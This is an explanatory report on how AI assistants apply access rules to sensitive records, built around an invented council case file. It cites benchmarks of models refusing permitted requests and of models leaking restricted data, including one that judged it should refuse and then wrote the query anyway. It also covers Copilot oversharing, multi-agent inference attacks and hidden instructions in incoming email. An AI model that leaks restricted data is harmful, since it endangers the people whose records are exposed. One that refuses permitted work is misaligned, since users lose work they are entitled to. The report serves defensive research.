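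The researchers compared three designs. The first gives one model the rules, the role and the question in a single prompt, and the model writes either a query or "Access Denied". The second uses one model to write the query without regard to permissions, then another to compare the query with the rules. The third uses a model fine-tuned on labeled examples.

Their main measure is the F1 score for refusals, which combines two others:

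precision = correct refusals ÷ all refusals

recall = correct refusals ÷ all requests that deserved a refusal

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 approaches 1 only when precision and recall are both high. For a council, recall matters more, because 1 − recall is the false-permit rate. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with no worked examples in the prompt:

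| Questions | Design | Precision | Recall | F1 | False permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Single prompt | 0.912 | 0.708 | 0.797 | 29% |
| Spider | With checker | 0.893 | 0.862 | 0.877 | 14% |
| BIRD | Single prompt | 0.649 | 0.762 | 0.701 | 24% |
| BIRD | With checker | 0.775 | 0.947 | 0.852 | 5% |

The checker helped a lot when the prompts contained no examples, raising F1 for all four models on both collections. Adding examples made the checker worse in all eight comparisons, and GPT-4o mini did worse with the checker than without it when the prompts included examples.

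F1 can also rise while a system leaks more, so a council that picks the design with the better F1 may pick the less safe one. Adding a checker raised the F1 of a small DeepSeek R1 model on Spider from 0.832 to 0.883, because it wrongly refused far fewer people. But its recall fell from 0.919 to 0.868, so the rate of false permits rose from 8 to 13 percent.

Fine-tuning worked well on familiar material. Mistral 7B, trained on Spider, scored 0.933 on new Spider questions, the best result in the study. On BIRD, which wasn't in its training data, it scored 0.663 and allowed 19 percent of the requests it should have refused. Almheiri and colleagues found similar rates, from 11 to 27 percent, in several of their role-trained models.

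### More rules, more mistakes

Longer access policies made all three designs less reliable. On BIRD, F1 fell from 0.81 with short policies to 0.63 with long ones for a single prompt, from 0.90 to 0.69 with a checker, and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned model. Most errors came from requests that were partly allowed, such as a query that joins a permitted table to a restricted one. This suggests that models could make similar errors with the mother's file in the invented case, where almost any question about the family touches both permitted and restricted material.

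Writing out the reasoning first helps models apply access rules. When Klisura and colleagues removed this step, GPT-4o mini's F1 on Spider dropped by about 0.08 with a checker and 0.09 without one.

OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark, tests how models handle requests from people who hold several permissions at once. It covers 40 types of permission, including limits on location, budget and access by outside vendors. Each question gives the model a person's permissions and a request, and the model must choose full access, partial access or rejection. Easy questions involve one permission, medium ones three and hard ones five.

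Scores for the sixteen models tested fell steeply as the questions got harder. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest, got 46 percent of the easy questions right, 24 percent of the medium ones and 13 percent of the hard ones. Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion weights, got 66, 49 and 22 percent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models of early 2025, had F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.86 on the easy questions, depending on which of the three answers was correct, and 0.24 to 0.28 on the hard ones.

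The scores on the hard set are too low to take at face value. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so a model that scores 13 percent must be systematically disagreeing with the answer key or giving answers that the grading program can't read. The key may be part of the problem. Mistral Small 3.1 generated the questions and expected answers from examples written by people, then had the best accuracy of the ten small and medium-sized models. Experts reviewed the hard set and corrected about 750 of its 20,000 items, but they may have missed others. The decline from easy to medium is more convincing, and it agrees with the results for longer policies.

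Klisura and colleagues found that a checker improved performance on partial-access cases by up to four times, so some of the difficulty comes from making one model do everything at once.

### The July 2026 benchmark

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these tests. It used 53 databases from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, which imitates company workloads and includes requests to change data. A language model invented plausible job roles for each database, and four experts reviewed them. Pairing roles with questions produced 21,502 test items. The rules specify which columns a role may use and what it may do with them, so a clerk might be able to read a payment but not change it.

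The violation rate is the share of all requests for which a model broke the rules, either by writing a query it should have refused or by using a forbidden column in an otherwise legitimate query.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 17.0% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version (2025) | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
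| DeepSeek V3.2, coding version (2025) | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Snowflake Arctic R1 7B (2025) | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

The last model, which specializes in writing SQL, refused almost no requests on BIRD, although 65 percent of the test items called for a refusal. The two DeepSeek versions differ greatly, which again suggests that reasoning before answering is a large part of applying a rule. But reasoning isn't enough by itself, because the Snowflake model also writes out its reasoning, and it often concluded that it should refuse and then wrote a query anyway.

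Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest violation rate on LiveSQLBench, but it wrongly refused 8.6 percent of all requests there. Only about a quarter of the requests should have been answered, so it refused roughly a third of those. GPT-5 refused about a fifth of them.

Some violations don't disclose restricted data. Fei and colleagues broke down violations for five models on BIRD. GPT-5 mini broke the rules in 12.7 percent of requests, but in about two-thirds of those cases its query used only columns that the role was allowed to read. The model should have refused in those cases because the permitted columns couldn't answer the question, so the user would get a misleading answer but no restricted data. Queries that tried to read a real forbidden column made up about 4.5 percent of requests.

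Removing the forbidden columns from the database description shown to the model reduced violations for the weaker models, but GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 12.7 to 26.8 percent. It seldom refused, and instead wrote queries using the remaining columns or correctly guessed the names of hidden ones. A database that enforces permissions would block the queries with guessed names but run the others. This is a problem for filtering, because a model that doesn't know something is missing may give a confident answer from what remains.

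Fine-tuning on Spider again made models more cautious but not more accurate. One eight-billion-parameter model's violations on Spider fell from 50 to 6 percent, but its false refusals rose from zero to 20 percent of all requests, and the share of permitted questions it answered correctly fell from 61 to 45 percent.

Case files usually need restrictions on particular people's records, which in a table means restrictions on rows. Fei and colleagues tested these briefly, with 298 items from five databases. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.2 percent of requests and wrongly refused 9.2 percent, while DeepSeek's coding version broke them in half of requests. The sample is small, but GPT-5's result is consistent with its performance on the main Spider test, except that it wrongly refused more often here.

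### What an error rate means in daily use

Here is an invented illustration. Staff at a large hospital group ask an assistant 5,000 questions a day that touch restricted data they may not see. Most of them mean no harm and don't know that the data is restricted. If the model wrongly answers 1 percent of these questions, the hospital has

5,000 × 0.01 = 50 disclosures a day,

or about 18,000 a year. At the 5.3 percent that GPT-4o mini reached on BIRD with a checker, there would be 265 a day. To get down to one disclosure a month, the model could make only one such mistake in about 150,000 questions.

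A family-services team would get far fewer of these questions. At 50 a day, the model with the 1 percent error rate would produce one disclosure every two days, and many of those would be trivial. But the errors would cluster in requests that mix open and restricted material, and among users who keep trying to get restricted material.

### Checking the same query with a program

For SQL, ordinary software can make this decision. It reads the query, lists the tables and columns the query uses, and compares the list with the user's permissions. Programs like this produced the answer keys that the models failed to match in both SQL benchmarks. Databases can also enforce the permissions when a query runs, and row-level security extends this to individual people's records. If the hospital's permissions are right, the database blocks all 50 daily disclosures.

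Fei and colleagues agree that the database should still make the final decision about access. They want models to understand permissions so that assistants are more useful. In their example, a sales analyst asks which departments earn the most per employee. The analyst can read the sales table but not the employee details that the obvious query needs, so the database blocks the query and returns an error message. A model that understood the rules could explain the refusal or suggest a version of the question that the analyst is allowed to ask.

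Checking permissions before starting could also save time. Klisura and colleagues simulated 2,000 requests to an assistant that rewrites a failed query up to three times. With the check, the assistant made 2,734 calls to the language model instead of 5,168, and the average wait fell from 4.4 seconds to 0.5. A developer could probably get much of this saving more easily by telling the software not to retry after a permission error.

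The strongest argument for relying on a model's judgment is that a program that checks queries can't interpret free text. It can detect that a query uses the address column, but not that the ninth paragraph of a visit note describes the house. Fazlija and colleagues make this argument for sensitivity awareness, though they see the model's judgment as a supplement to ordinary access controls.

This reply is right about the limits of the program, but these benchmarks offer little evidence that models do better, because they mainly test models on tables or short statements of permission, which software can already handle. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that database controls could handle their test data, but argue that a model that fails on simple tables is more likely to fail on messy documents. That seems probable but not certain, since language models are built to read prose. Klisura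 and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to summaries and reports, where violations are subtler and harder to count.

The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues' tests on mixed health-care documents. The two models they tested still leaked information in many cases when the prompt included access rules, but both models are small and now old.

Neither a program nor a model can stop people from guessing restricted facts from permitted ones. Fei and colleagues give the example of working out a salary from an hourly wage and the number of hours worked, which their benchmark doesn't count as a violation. Fazlija and colleagues put a number on the problem. Suppose a secret has G possible values, and let p be the average chance that the best guess from permitted information is right. On a scale where 0 is blind guessing and 1 is certainty, such a guesser always scores at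 least

(p − 1/G) ÷ (1 − 1/G).

If the mother could be living in any of four districts, and a reader can guess the right one from the name of the children's school 70 percent of the time, the score is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.6, even if the assistant refuses every question about her address. A fair test should therefore count only what the assistant reveals beyond what the reader could already work out.

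### What would settle the point

For tables, the results already favor the program, and a better model wouldn't change that, because the program takes little compute and makes no mistakes of this kind. For free text, someone would have to test current models on realistic case notes that mix open and restricted facts. The rules should include exceptions for individuals, like the one for the partner's cousin, and some test users should repeatedly try to get around the rules. The researchers should report false permits and false refusals separately, because a combined score can improve while disclosures increase.

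The test would also have to be large. By a standard rule of thumb, a model that makes no false permits in n independent trials very likely has a true false-permit rate below 3 ÷ n. Showing that the hospital would have no more than one disclosure a month would therefore take about 450,000 trials with no false permits. Software can generate that many, but near-copies of the same question would count for less because they aren't independent.

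For mixed notes, the model should be compared with the council's alternatives, which are to withhold the whole note or pay staff to label each paragraph. There would be a strong case for letting a 2026 model make those decisions if it made fewer false permits than trained staff on the same notes and released much more of the permitted text than a whole-note filter. If it still leaked in one answer out of a hundred, the council should keep withholding any note that could reveal where the mother lives.

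## What reaches users despite a permission check

Software that checks requests against a list of permissions doesn't make the mistakes that language models make, but it enforces the list even when the list is wrong. It also can't control what people deduce from the records they are allowed to read, or where they save what they write afterward. Much of the evidence on wrong lists and failed checks comes from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organization's email and shared documents.

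### Files that were open but hard to find

On December 1, 2026, a technology consultant posted a TikTok sketch about Brenda, a fictional office worker who asks Copilot to help write her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a secret restructuring plan and advises her to plan around losing her job in February. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that security specialists take the risk seriously. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells software for policing AI agents, described "many cases" in which agents gave employees information they should not have had. Bargury has a product to sell and gave no figures, but such leaks are plausible.

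Copilot inherits users' existing permissions, and Microsoft says it shows people only the organizational data they may already view. Even with a perfect filter, Brenda's employer could therefore expose the secret if somebody had saved the plan on a site that the whole company can open. Microsoft calls this oversharing and counts it among the most common risks for companies that introduce Copilot.

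Suppose a council's transport officer keeps a spreadsheet of school taxi bookings on a site open to all staff. One row lists the mother's children and their pickup address. The partner's cousin could always have opened this file, but finding the row would have meant knowing that the transport team had a site, guessing that it held something useful and reading through the spreadsheet. A keyword search would have helped only if the cousin typed a word in the file. With an assistant, the cousin can ask how the children get to school. Retrieval finds the spreadsheet by its subject, and the model picks out the row.

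The cousin's permissions haven't changed, but using them now takes seconds. According to Bargury, companies built their permission systems for humans and relied on the effort involved to deter curious people, but agents don't get tired or frustrated. People can also come across a secret without looking for it, as Brenda did.

Supporters of filtering can fairly blame the council for this mistake rather than the filter, but organizations seem to make it often. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey by Syskit, a company that specializes in governing Microsoft 365. Syskit surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organizations with at least 500 employees. Of these, 76 percent had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43 percent had completed a thorough review of permissions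 first. In 41 percent of the organizations, some sites were open to all staff.

Many respondents were also overconfident. Eighty-three percent said they knew exactly who could open sensitive data at any moment, but only 4 percent could produce a complete access report within an hour, and 55 percent would need a day or longer. Nine percent let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it, rather than those of the person asking. If an IT manager sets up such an agent for the whole office, everyone who uses it may get answers from the manager's files.

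Another survey suggests that security leaders know about the problem. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two-thirds of organizations had delayed or canceled Copilot. Of those, 73 percent, or about half of all the organizations surveyed, feared that it would bring up confidential information. The survey came from CoreView, which, like Syskit, benefits when customers worry about permissions, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, people rarely exaggerate their own negligence, and more than half of Syskit's respondents admitted to doing only a partial review or none.

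Case management systems probably have more reliable permissions than shared document sites, because staff deliberately restrict files that would be dangerous to expose. But information from case files also ends up elsewhere. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, guidance for English health and care organizations, notes that their Microsoft software may hold emails about patients, lists of people receiving care and letters from consultants, even though the patient record systems are separate. It warns that Copilot may show staff data that they can open but shouldn't, or that they didn't know they could open. Many NHS organizations also share one Microsoft environment, so staff at one may find another's files if someone has set them to public.

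NHS England recommends reviewing role-based permissions, deleting records that are past their retention date and moving anything Copilot shouldn't read. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends Restricted Content Discovery, a Microsoft feature that removes chosen sites from Copilot's view. That works for sites an administrator knows are sensitive, but nobody would think to exclude the taxi bookings. A council would be safer letting the assistant search only sites that a named owner has reviewed. The assistant would find less at first, but staff complaints about missing documents would show the council which sites to review next.

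### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Microsoft customers can also restrict what Copilot itself may process. An organization can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy that keeps anything with that label out of Copilot's answers, even when the person asking wrote the email.

On January 21, 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails despite labels and policies meant to prevent it. Microsoft posted advisory CW1226324 on February 3, blaming a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. By February 10 Microsoft was rolling out a fix, which it expected to finish by February 24. The fault therefore lasted at least three weeks for some customers.

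The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for NHS workers in England. According to the technology news site TahawulTech, the NHS told the BBC that the emails' contents had stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed.

Microsoft gave ITPro a similar reply, reported in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. It said nobody had gained "access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". It acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails and had not.

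Microsoft is probably right that nobody's permissions changed, because people were asking Copilot about their own email. But customers had set the policy to control what the software could process, not who could read the emails. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, therefore treats the fault as a failure to enforce policy, even though user permissions remained in effect.

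A council has good reasons to want both controls. Suppose one of the mother's two named workers emails the other about her new address and labels the message Confidential. On Friday the same worker asks Copilot to draft an update on the week's work, then pastes the draft onto the team's page. The draft includes the address, which the worker was entitled to read but the team as a whole wasn't. Microsoft's reply covers what Copilot showed to each user but doesn't address where those users put the summaries.

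It also leaves open whose words Copilot summarized. A sent message often quotes earlier ones, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read entire threads, including incoming email. In its reply, Microsoft didn't say how many messages the fault affected. Office365ITPros wanted a post-incident report to explain whether the fault had always existed or came from a later change.

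The fault complicates the argument that a program's consistency makes it safer than a model. A model that ignores 1 percent of labels makes scattered mistakes, whereas a faulty program can ignore every label in a folder. But consistency also makes such a fault easier to find. As Office365ITPros points out, Sent Items was an easy folder to test, since confidential email routinely ends up there. A council could find a fault like this one within a day by putting a labeled dummy record in every place its assistant searches and asking for it each morning.

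Office365ITPros ran a similar test after the fix, using a confidential email about an imaginary "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the contents. The block worked, but the reply revealed that the restricted email existed, which is harmless only when the person asking wrote it.

A control can also have gaps without any fault in the code. On February 19, Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that from mid-April it would extend its block on Copilot processing to labeled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in all storage locations, including the user's own device. Until then, the block covered labeled files only in some locations.

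These gaps are a reason to put the check as close to the records as possible. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites a test in which row-level security, applied by the database itself, cut leaks between customers from 0.2 percent to zero across 1,000 queries. The test is only weak evidence, since that is a drop from about two leaks to none. However, a check in the database covers every program that uses the database.

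Incoming messages can also carry hidden instructions that an assistant may follow. Microsoft has postponed until June 2027 the general release of an option to keep outside email away from Copilot.

### Deducing what the filter removed

Database researchers have long known that people can work out restricted information by combining answers they are allowed to see. They call this the inference problem. For example, a payroll database may hide individual salaries but show each department's total. If the total rises from £412,000 to £447,000 when one person joins and nothing else changes, that person earns £35,000.

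An assistant can meet the formal condition for filtering and still help someone find a secret if the permitted records already point to it.

Suppose a member of the family-services team in the invented case knows only that the mother has moved to one of 50 equally likely towns. The chance that she lives in a particular town is 1 in 50, or odds of 1 to 49. The ordinary notes never name the town, but they contain three harmless details. Each has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the detail is if the family lives in that town than if it lives elsewhere.

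| Detail in the ordinary notes | Likelihood ratio | Chance of that town from this detail alone | Chance after adding it to those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The children like the Thursday market | 5 | 9% | 9% |
| The worker's train takes 40 minutes | 4 | 8% | 29% |
| The mother sings in a choir at an old mill | 3 | 6% | 55% |

If the three details are independent, the ratios multiply:

(1 ÷ 49) × 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ÷ 49

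Odds of 60 to 49 are a probability of 60 ÷ 109, or about 55 percent. No single detail raises the chance above 9 percent, so someone checking the notes one at a time would have little reason to restrict any of them. Together, the details make this town more likely than the other 49 combined, which is enough for a violent man who is willing to drive there and search.

Real clues often overlap, so this calculation overstates the chance. If every market town in the area were about 40 minutes away by train, the second detail would add nothing to the first, and the chance would be only 23 percent. But a long file would contain more than three clues. One more independent detail with a ratio of 4 would raise the chance from 55 to 83 percent.

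Language models are good at this kind of deduction. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models real people's Reddit comments and asked for facts such as the writer's location, income and sex. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that the test covered 520 hand-labeled profiles. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 84.6 percent of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as people doing the same task and took about a 240th of the time. Removing identifying details from the text didn't reliably stop them.

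Humans made the labels, so the score shows that a model can match a careful human reader, not that it can see things no human could. The survey similarly says that these models speed up a risk that already existed. But speed matters in a council, as it does with overshared files, because almost nobody would have bothered to read 300 notes with a map beside them, even though any team member could have.

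More recent work has gone from guessing facts about people to identifying them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts identifying details from the writing of someone who uses a false name, searches for people with similar details, and has a model compare the best candidates. With internet access, the paper's agent identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, which would take a human investigator hours. The paper concludes that "practical obscurity" no longer protects people who write under false names. The same probably applies to a case file with only the names removed.

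Even very short texts can reveal private facts without stating them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that saw only an incoming request and an assistant's reply could guess private facts about the assistant's user. For example, a hotel booking that asked for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast pointed to diabetes. The researchers subtracted guesses that were right even when the assistant knew nothing sensitive. Three recent assistants, instructed to protect privacy, named the private fact in less than 1 percent of cases. But in 16 to 25 percent of cases, at least one of five replies let the other model identify it within three guesses. A test that searches replies for forbidden words would miss nearly all of these leaks.

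### Clues spread over several answers

A careful user could also spread the questions out. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) distinguishes between secrets that someone can deduce from one answer and secrets that emerge only from combining two or more. Leaks of the second kind are harder to prevent because no single answer contains anything the software would block.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, used 119 invented scenarios to test whether an attacker could work out a sensitive fact from information divided among several AI agents, none of which held the fact itself. One agent might match customer numbers to names, another match those numbers to purchases, and a third hold insurance claims. By questioning each in turn, an attacker could learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to monitor his heart.

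When the agents only reasoned before answering, two of the three models tested blocked just 31 to 39 percent of the sensitive requests. When each agent also considered what the questioner might be trying to learn, the models blocked 89 to 97 percent, but they helped with only 53 to 62 percent of harmless requests, compared with 65 to 76 percent before. Letting the agents share their histories of questions and vote, with any one of them able to refuse, was a better compromise. They then blocked 86 to 90 percent of sensitive requests and helped with 66 to 70 percent of harmless ones.

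The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the answers, so an ordinary snoop would probably do worse. But in the council's case, the snoop would have an assistant to combine them. Even the voting agents would have let through at least one sensitive request in ten, which is too many for a secret address. The agents also knew only what the attacker had asked them, and a team member could ask two questions months apart or get the last clue from a colleague.

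*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the problem unsolved in general. It suggests recording which sources contributed to each result, tracing how one result depends on another, and writing rules about which sources an assistant may combine. For instance, a council could stop its assistant from combining visit notes with travel claims for any family at a secret address. Such a rule helps only if someone has anticipated the combination.

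The inference problem supports Camden's policy of restricting a whole case, even though that keeps useful notes from colleagues. If only the mother's address field were locked, the team could still read about the market, the train and the choir, and could infer from them where she lives.

As a possible compromise, the council could give a protected family's notes to a capable model before opening them to the team, and ask it to guess the town. If it guessed well, the council could restrict the passages that helped most and try again. This could reveal leaks before the cousin finds them. The method is untested on case files, and it would miss clues that only a relative would recognize, such as the mother's fondness for a place where she spent childhood holidays.

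### Summaries that outlive the check

Later permission checks can miss the address once it appears in derived text, such as a summary that a named worker pastes into the file as an ordinary note. Software also makes some copies automatically. NHS England explains that Copilot stores each user's prompts and its responses in that user's mailbox. If a worker leaves the mother's case, the council can block their access to the address field at once, but an old answer containing the address may still be in their mailbox.

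The standard remedy is label propagation, in which derived text keeps the restrictions of everything that went into it. Each record carries a label listing who may read it. A new text gets the names that appear on all of its sources' lists:

readers of the summary = readers of source 1 ∩ readers of source 2 ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means "the names on both lists". If {A, B, C} may read one note and {B, D} may read another, only B may read a summary of the two:

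{A, B, C} ∩ {B, D} = {B}

A and C must not see the summary because it may reveal the second note, and D must not see it because it may reveal the first. This rule applies even if the summary uses almost nothing from one of the notes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as a deliberately cautious default.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft researchers built this rule into FIDES, a system that controls what an assistant may do with the data it has read. Every search result arrives with a label, and designers can label a whole result or each field in it. As the model reads more, the list of people allowed to see information from the conversation shrinks. Before the assistant sends anything, an ordinary program checks the recipients and allows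 the message only if all of them are on the list.

Saving a note effectively sends it to everyone who can open it. If the mother's address has entered the conversation, the list of permitted readers contains only the two named workers. Saving the summary as an ordinary note would therefore fail, because the rest of the team could read it. The assistant could offer to save it where only those two workers can see it.

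FIDES can also keep the list from shrinking by hiding data from the main model. When a search returns something more restricted than the conversation so far, the software stores it under a placeholder name and shows the model only the name. The model can still use the hidden data. For example, if a named worker asks for a visit sheet, the model can have the software fill in the address box from the placeholder, without ever reading the address.

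If the model needs information about the hidden text, it can ask a second, isolated model a question whose answer must fit a fixed form, such as yes or no. The council could then let some people who may not read the address learn whether it is inside the borough, much as a hospital might show bed managers a one-word result.

FIDES doesn't protect against everything an observer could learn from the assistant's actions. If the assistant books a taxi only for families outside the borough, anyone who can see the bookings can learn that the mother lives outside it, even though no message contains her address. Costa and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee because a stricter one would essentially stop the assistant from taking any publicly visible action after reading something secret.

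On AgentDojo, a public set of tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies. It completed 8 percent more tasks than a simpler assistant under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used OpenAI's o1. These results suggest that an assistant can remain useful under strict rules. They are weaker evidence that lists of permitted readers would work on case files, because the attacks in AgentDojo are attempts to hijack an assistant.

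Labels also have to last as long as the text. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that earlier systems of this type erase their labels when a task ends. It instead attaches a label to each stored memory and adds a digital signature so that the software can detect tampering. *Flowsh* (2026) does something similar for files, though it gives each file a single label. A council that let its assistant save notes would need its case system to store and enforce these labels too. Even then, if a worker copied text from the screen into a new email, the label would be lost unless the email program also tracked it.

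### When nobody may read the result

The main objection to label propagation is that the lists of permitted readers can only get shorter. In the invented case, only the two named workers may read the address. The treating clinician may read the psychologist's note, but the two workers may not. The two lists have no name in common, so nobody may read a summary that draws on both the address and the note.

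Long summaries have the same problem even when each source is widely available. Suppose a team has 12 members, and each of ten notes is open to a random 80 percent of them. The average number who may read a summary of all ten is

12 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1.3

With twenty notes it is about 0.14, so usually nobody could read the summary. Permissions in a real team overlap more than this, because the same few people tend to lack access to everything, but the list of permitted readers still tends to shrink as notes are added. If next week's summary draws on this week's, its list can only stay the same or shrink further.

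Security researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of AI agents to test whether a better layout could prevent it. Any agent that touched sensitive data was treated as sensitive from then on. Fewer steps became sensitive when agents could communicate directly, when there were more agents and when a few of them handled all the sensitive data. But more agents meant more connections to monitor, and some unnecessary restriction remained even in the ideal layout. The simulation used no language models and only two levels of sensitivity, so it shows which designs help but doesn't measure how much a council would gain from them.

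Developers can slow the creep by labeling smaller pieces. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that a single label for a whole session makes most of an assistant's memory unusable, so it labels each remembered item separately. *SPA* (2026) checks each item before displaying it and removes only those the user may not see. A summary could keep the address in its own paragraph, with its own access list. This approach fails when a sentence combines two sources, as sentences in good summaries often do.

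Another option is to identify which sources affected the answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone, so the new text needs only their labels. *GIF* (2026) instead measures how much the model's output would change if a passage changed slightly. Someone then has to decide how much influence is too much, and a house number could fall below that threshold because it is a very small part of a long summary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still describes tracking labels through language models as an open problem.

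An easier solution for most summaries, such as the nightly summary for the team, is to choose the readers first and use only records that all of them may open. The hard cases are those where the restricted record is the reason for writing, as when someone must warn colleagues not to send letters to the mother's old address.

For these, somebody has to make an exception. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that once an assistant may not send something because a recipient isn't on the list, no amount of further reading will fix it. Reading another record can remove names but never add them. Their system therefore offers other ways forward:

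- An authorized person or program can approve one exact message to one set of recipients. The labels don't change, so the next message needs a new approval.
- An approved program, called a sanitizer, can remove the restricted details and give the cleaned text a longer list of readers.
- The assistant can read the restricted record in a temporary copy of the conversation, which may return only an answer from a fixed set. The main conversation keeps its original list.

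In 1,320 test episodes with these protections, the researchers saw no successful attack. The assistant's utility was between 64 and 91 percent, so some work still failed or needed a person to step in.

Kolluri and colleagues also prefer approval for single actions. Their assistant can ask a user to vouch that a document is trustworthy, and that approval covers everything the assistant then does with the document. They decided against a similar request to loosen restrictions on private data, because whether that is appropriate depends too much on the situation. This is sensible for casework, where a manager may agree to give the police the mother's address tonight without agreeing to give it to the school next week.

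Anyone who approves an exception or a sanitizer also faces the inference problem. A sanitizer can delete the street and postcode from a summary but leave in the market, the train and the choir. Before the council lets more people read the cleaned version, somebody should check what those readers could work out from it.

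## Do assistants withhold what the recipient should not get?

When a named worker asks for a letter to the children's school, the mother's address passes every permission check and enters the context window. The assistant then has to leave the address out of the letter and still tell the school what it needs to know.

Researchers have tested this kind of restraint since 2023. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) introduced ConfAIde, a series of tests that starts with how sensitive people find different types of information and moves on to more complicated social situations. GPT-4 revealed private information in the wrong setting 39 percent of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). *PrivacyLens* (2024) had models write the final message in a task instead of answering questions about privacy, and found that they often leak information even when they can identify the norm against sharing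 it. These early tests usually involved one secret and very little other text, so they are much simpler than working with a case file.

### Messages at work

CI-Work, which Fu and colleagues at Microsoft and Huazhong University released in April 2026, is closer to casework. It has 125 invented office scenarios, split evenly among five directions of communication: up to a superior, down to staff, across to a colleague, diagonally to another part of the organization, and out to an external party. An assistant searches simulated email, chats and meeting notes, then writes to the recipient. In each scenario it finds four essential items, which the recipient needs, and four sensitive items, which the recipient shouldn't get. The simulator may place a sensitive item inside harmless text, as in a mixed visit note.

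Three measures describe the result:

leakage = sensitive items disclosed ÷ all sensitive items

violation = 1 if the message discloses any sensitive item, and 0 otherwise

conveyance = essential items included ÷ all essential items

Suppose the school needs the children's names, the dates they missed, the reason and the worker's phone number. A letter that leaves out only the phone number has a conveyance of 75 percent. If it also includes the mother's address, but none of three other sensitive facts, its leakage is 25 percent and it counts as a violation. For the mother, violation is the more important measure, because one leaked fact can be enough to harm her.

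The table gives each model's average over the five directions.

| Model | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
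| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but it left out almost half of what recipients needed. GPT-4o's violation rate was about 6 percentage points higher, and it conveyed 34 points more of the needed information. Across all combinations of model and direction, those that conveyed more also tended to leak more.

Models were generally more careful with outsiders than with people inside the company. GPT-4.1 committed a violation in 8 percent of messages to outsiders and 43 percent of messages to superiors. This is mildly encouraging for letters to schools and landlords, though there were only 25 scenarios for each type of recipient.

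### Longer files and pushier requests

Case files contain far more than eight relevant facts. When Fu and colleagues raised the number of items of each kind from one to twelve, GPT-5's violations rose steadily and its conveyance fell, even though it leaked a smaller share of the sensitive items. Some of the rise in violations comes from having more sensitive items that could leak. If each has a 5 percent chance of getting into a message, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with four items and 46 percent with twelve. Longer items improved conveyance but also increased leakage and violations.

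The wording of the request also matters. GPT-5's violations rose substantially when the user asked it to be thorough and concrete, as a busy social worker might easily do, and nearly doubled when the user listed relevant material without checking it for sensitivity. Conveyance fell in both cases, so the extra disclosures didn't make the messages more useful.

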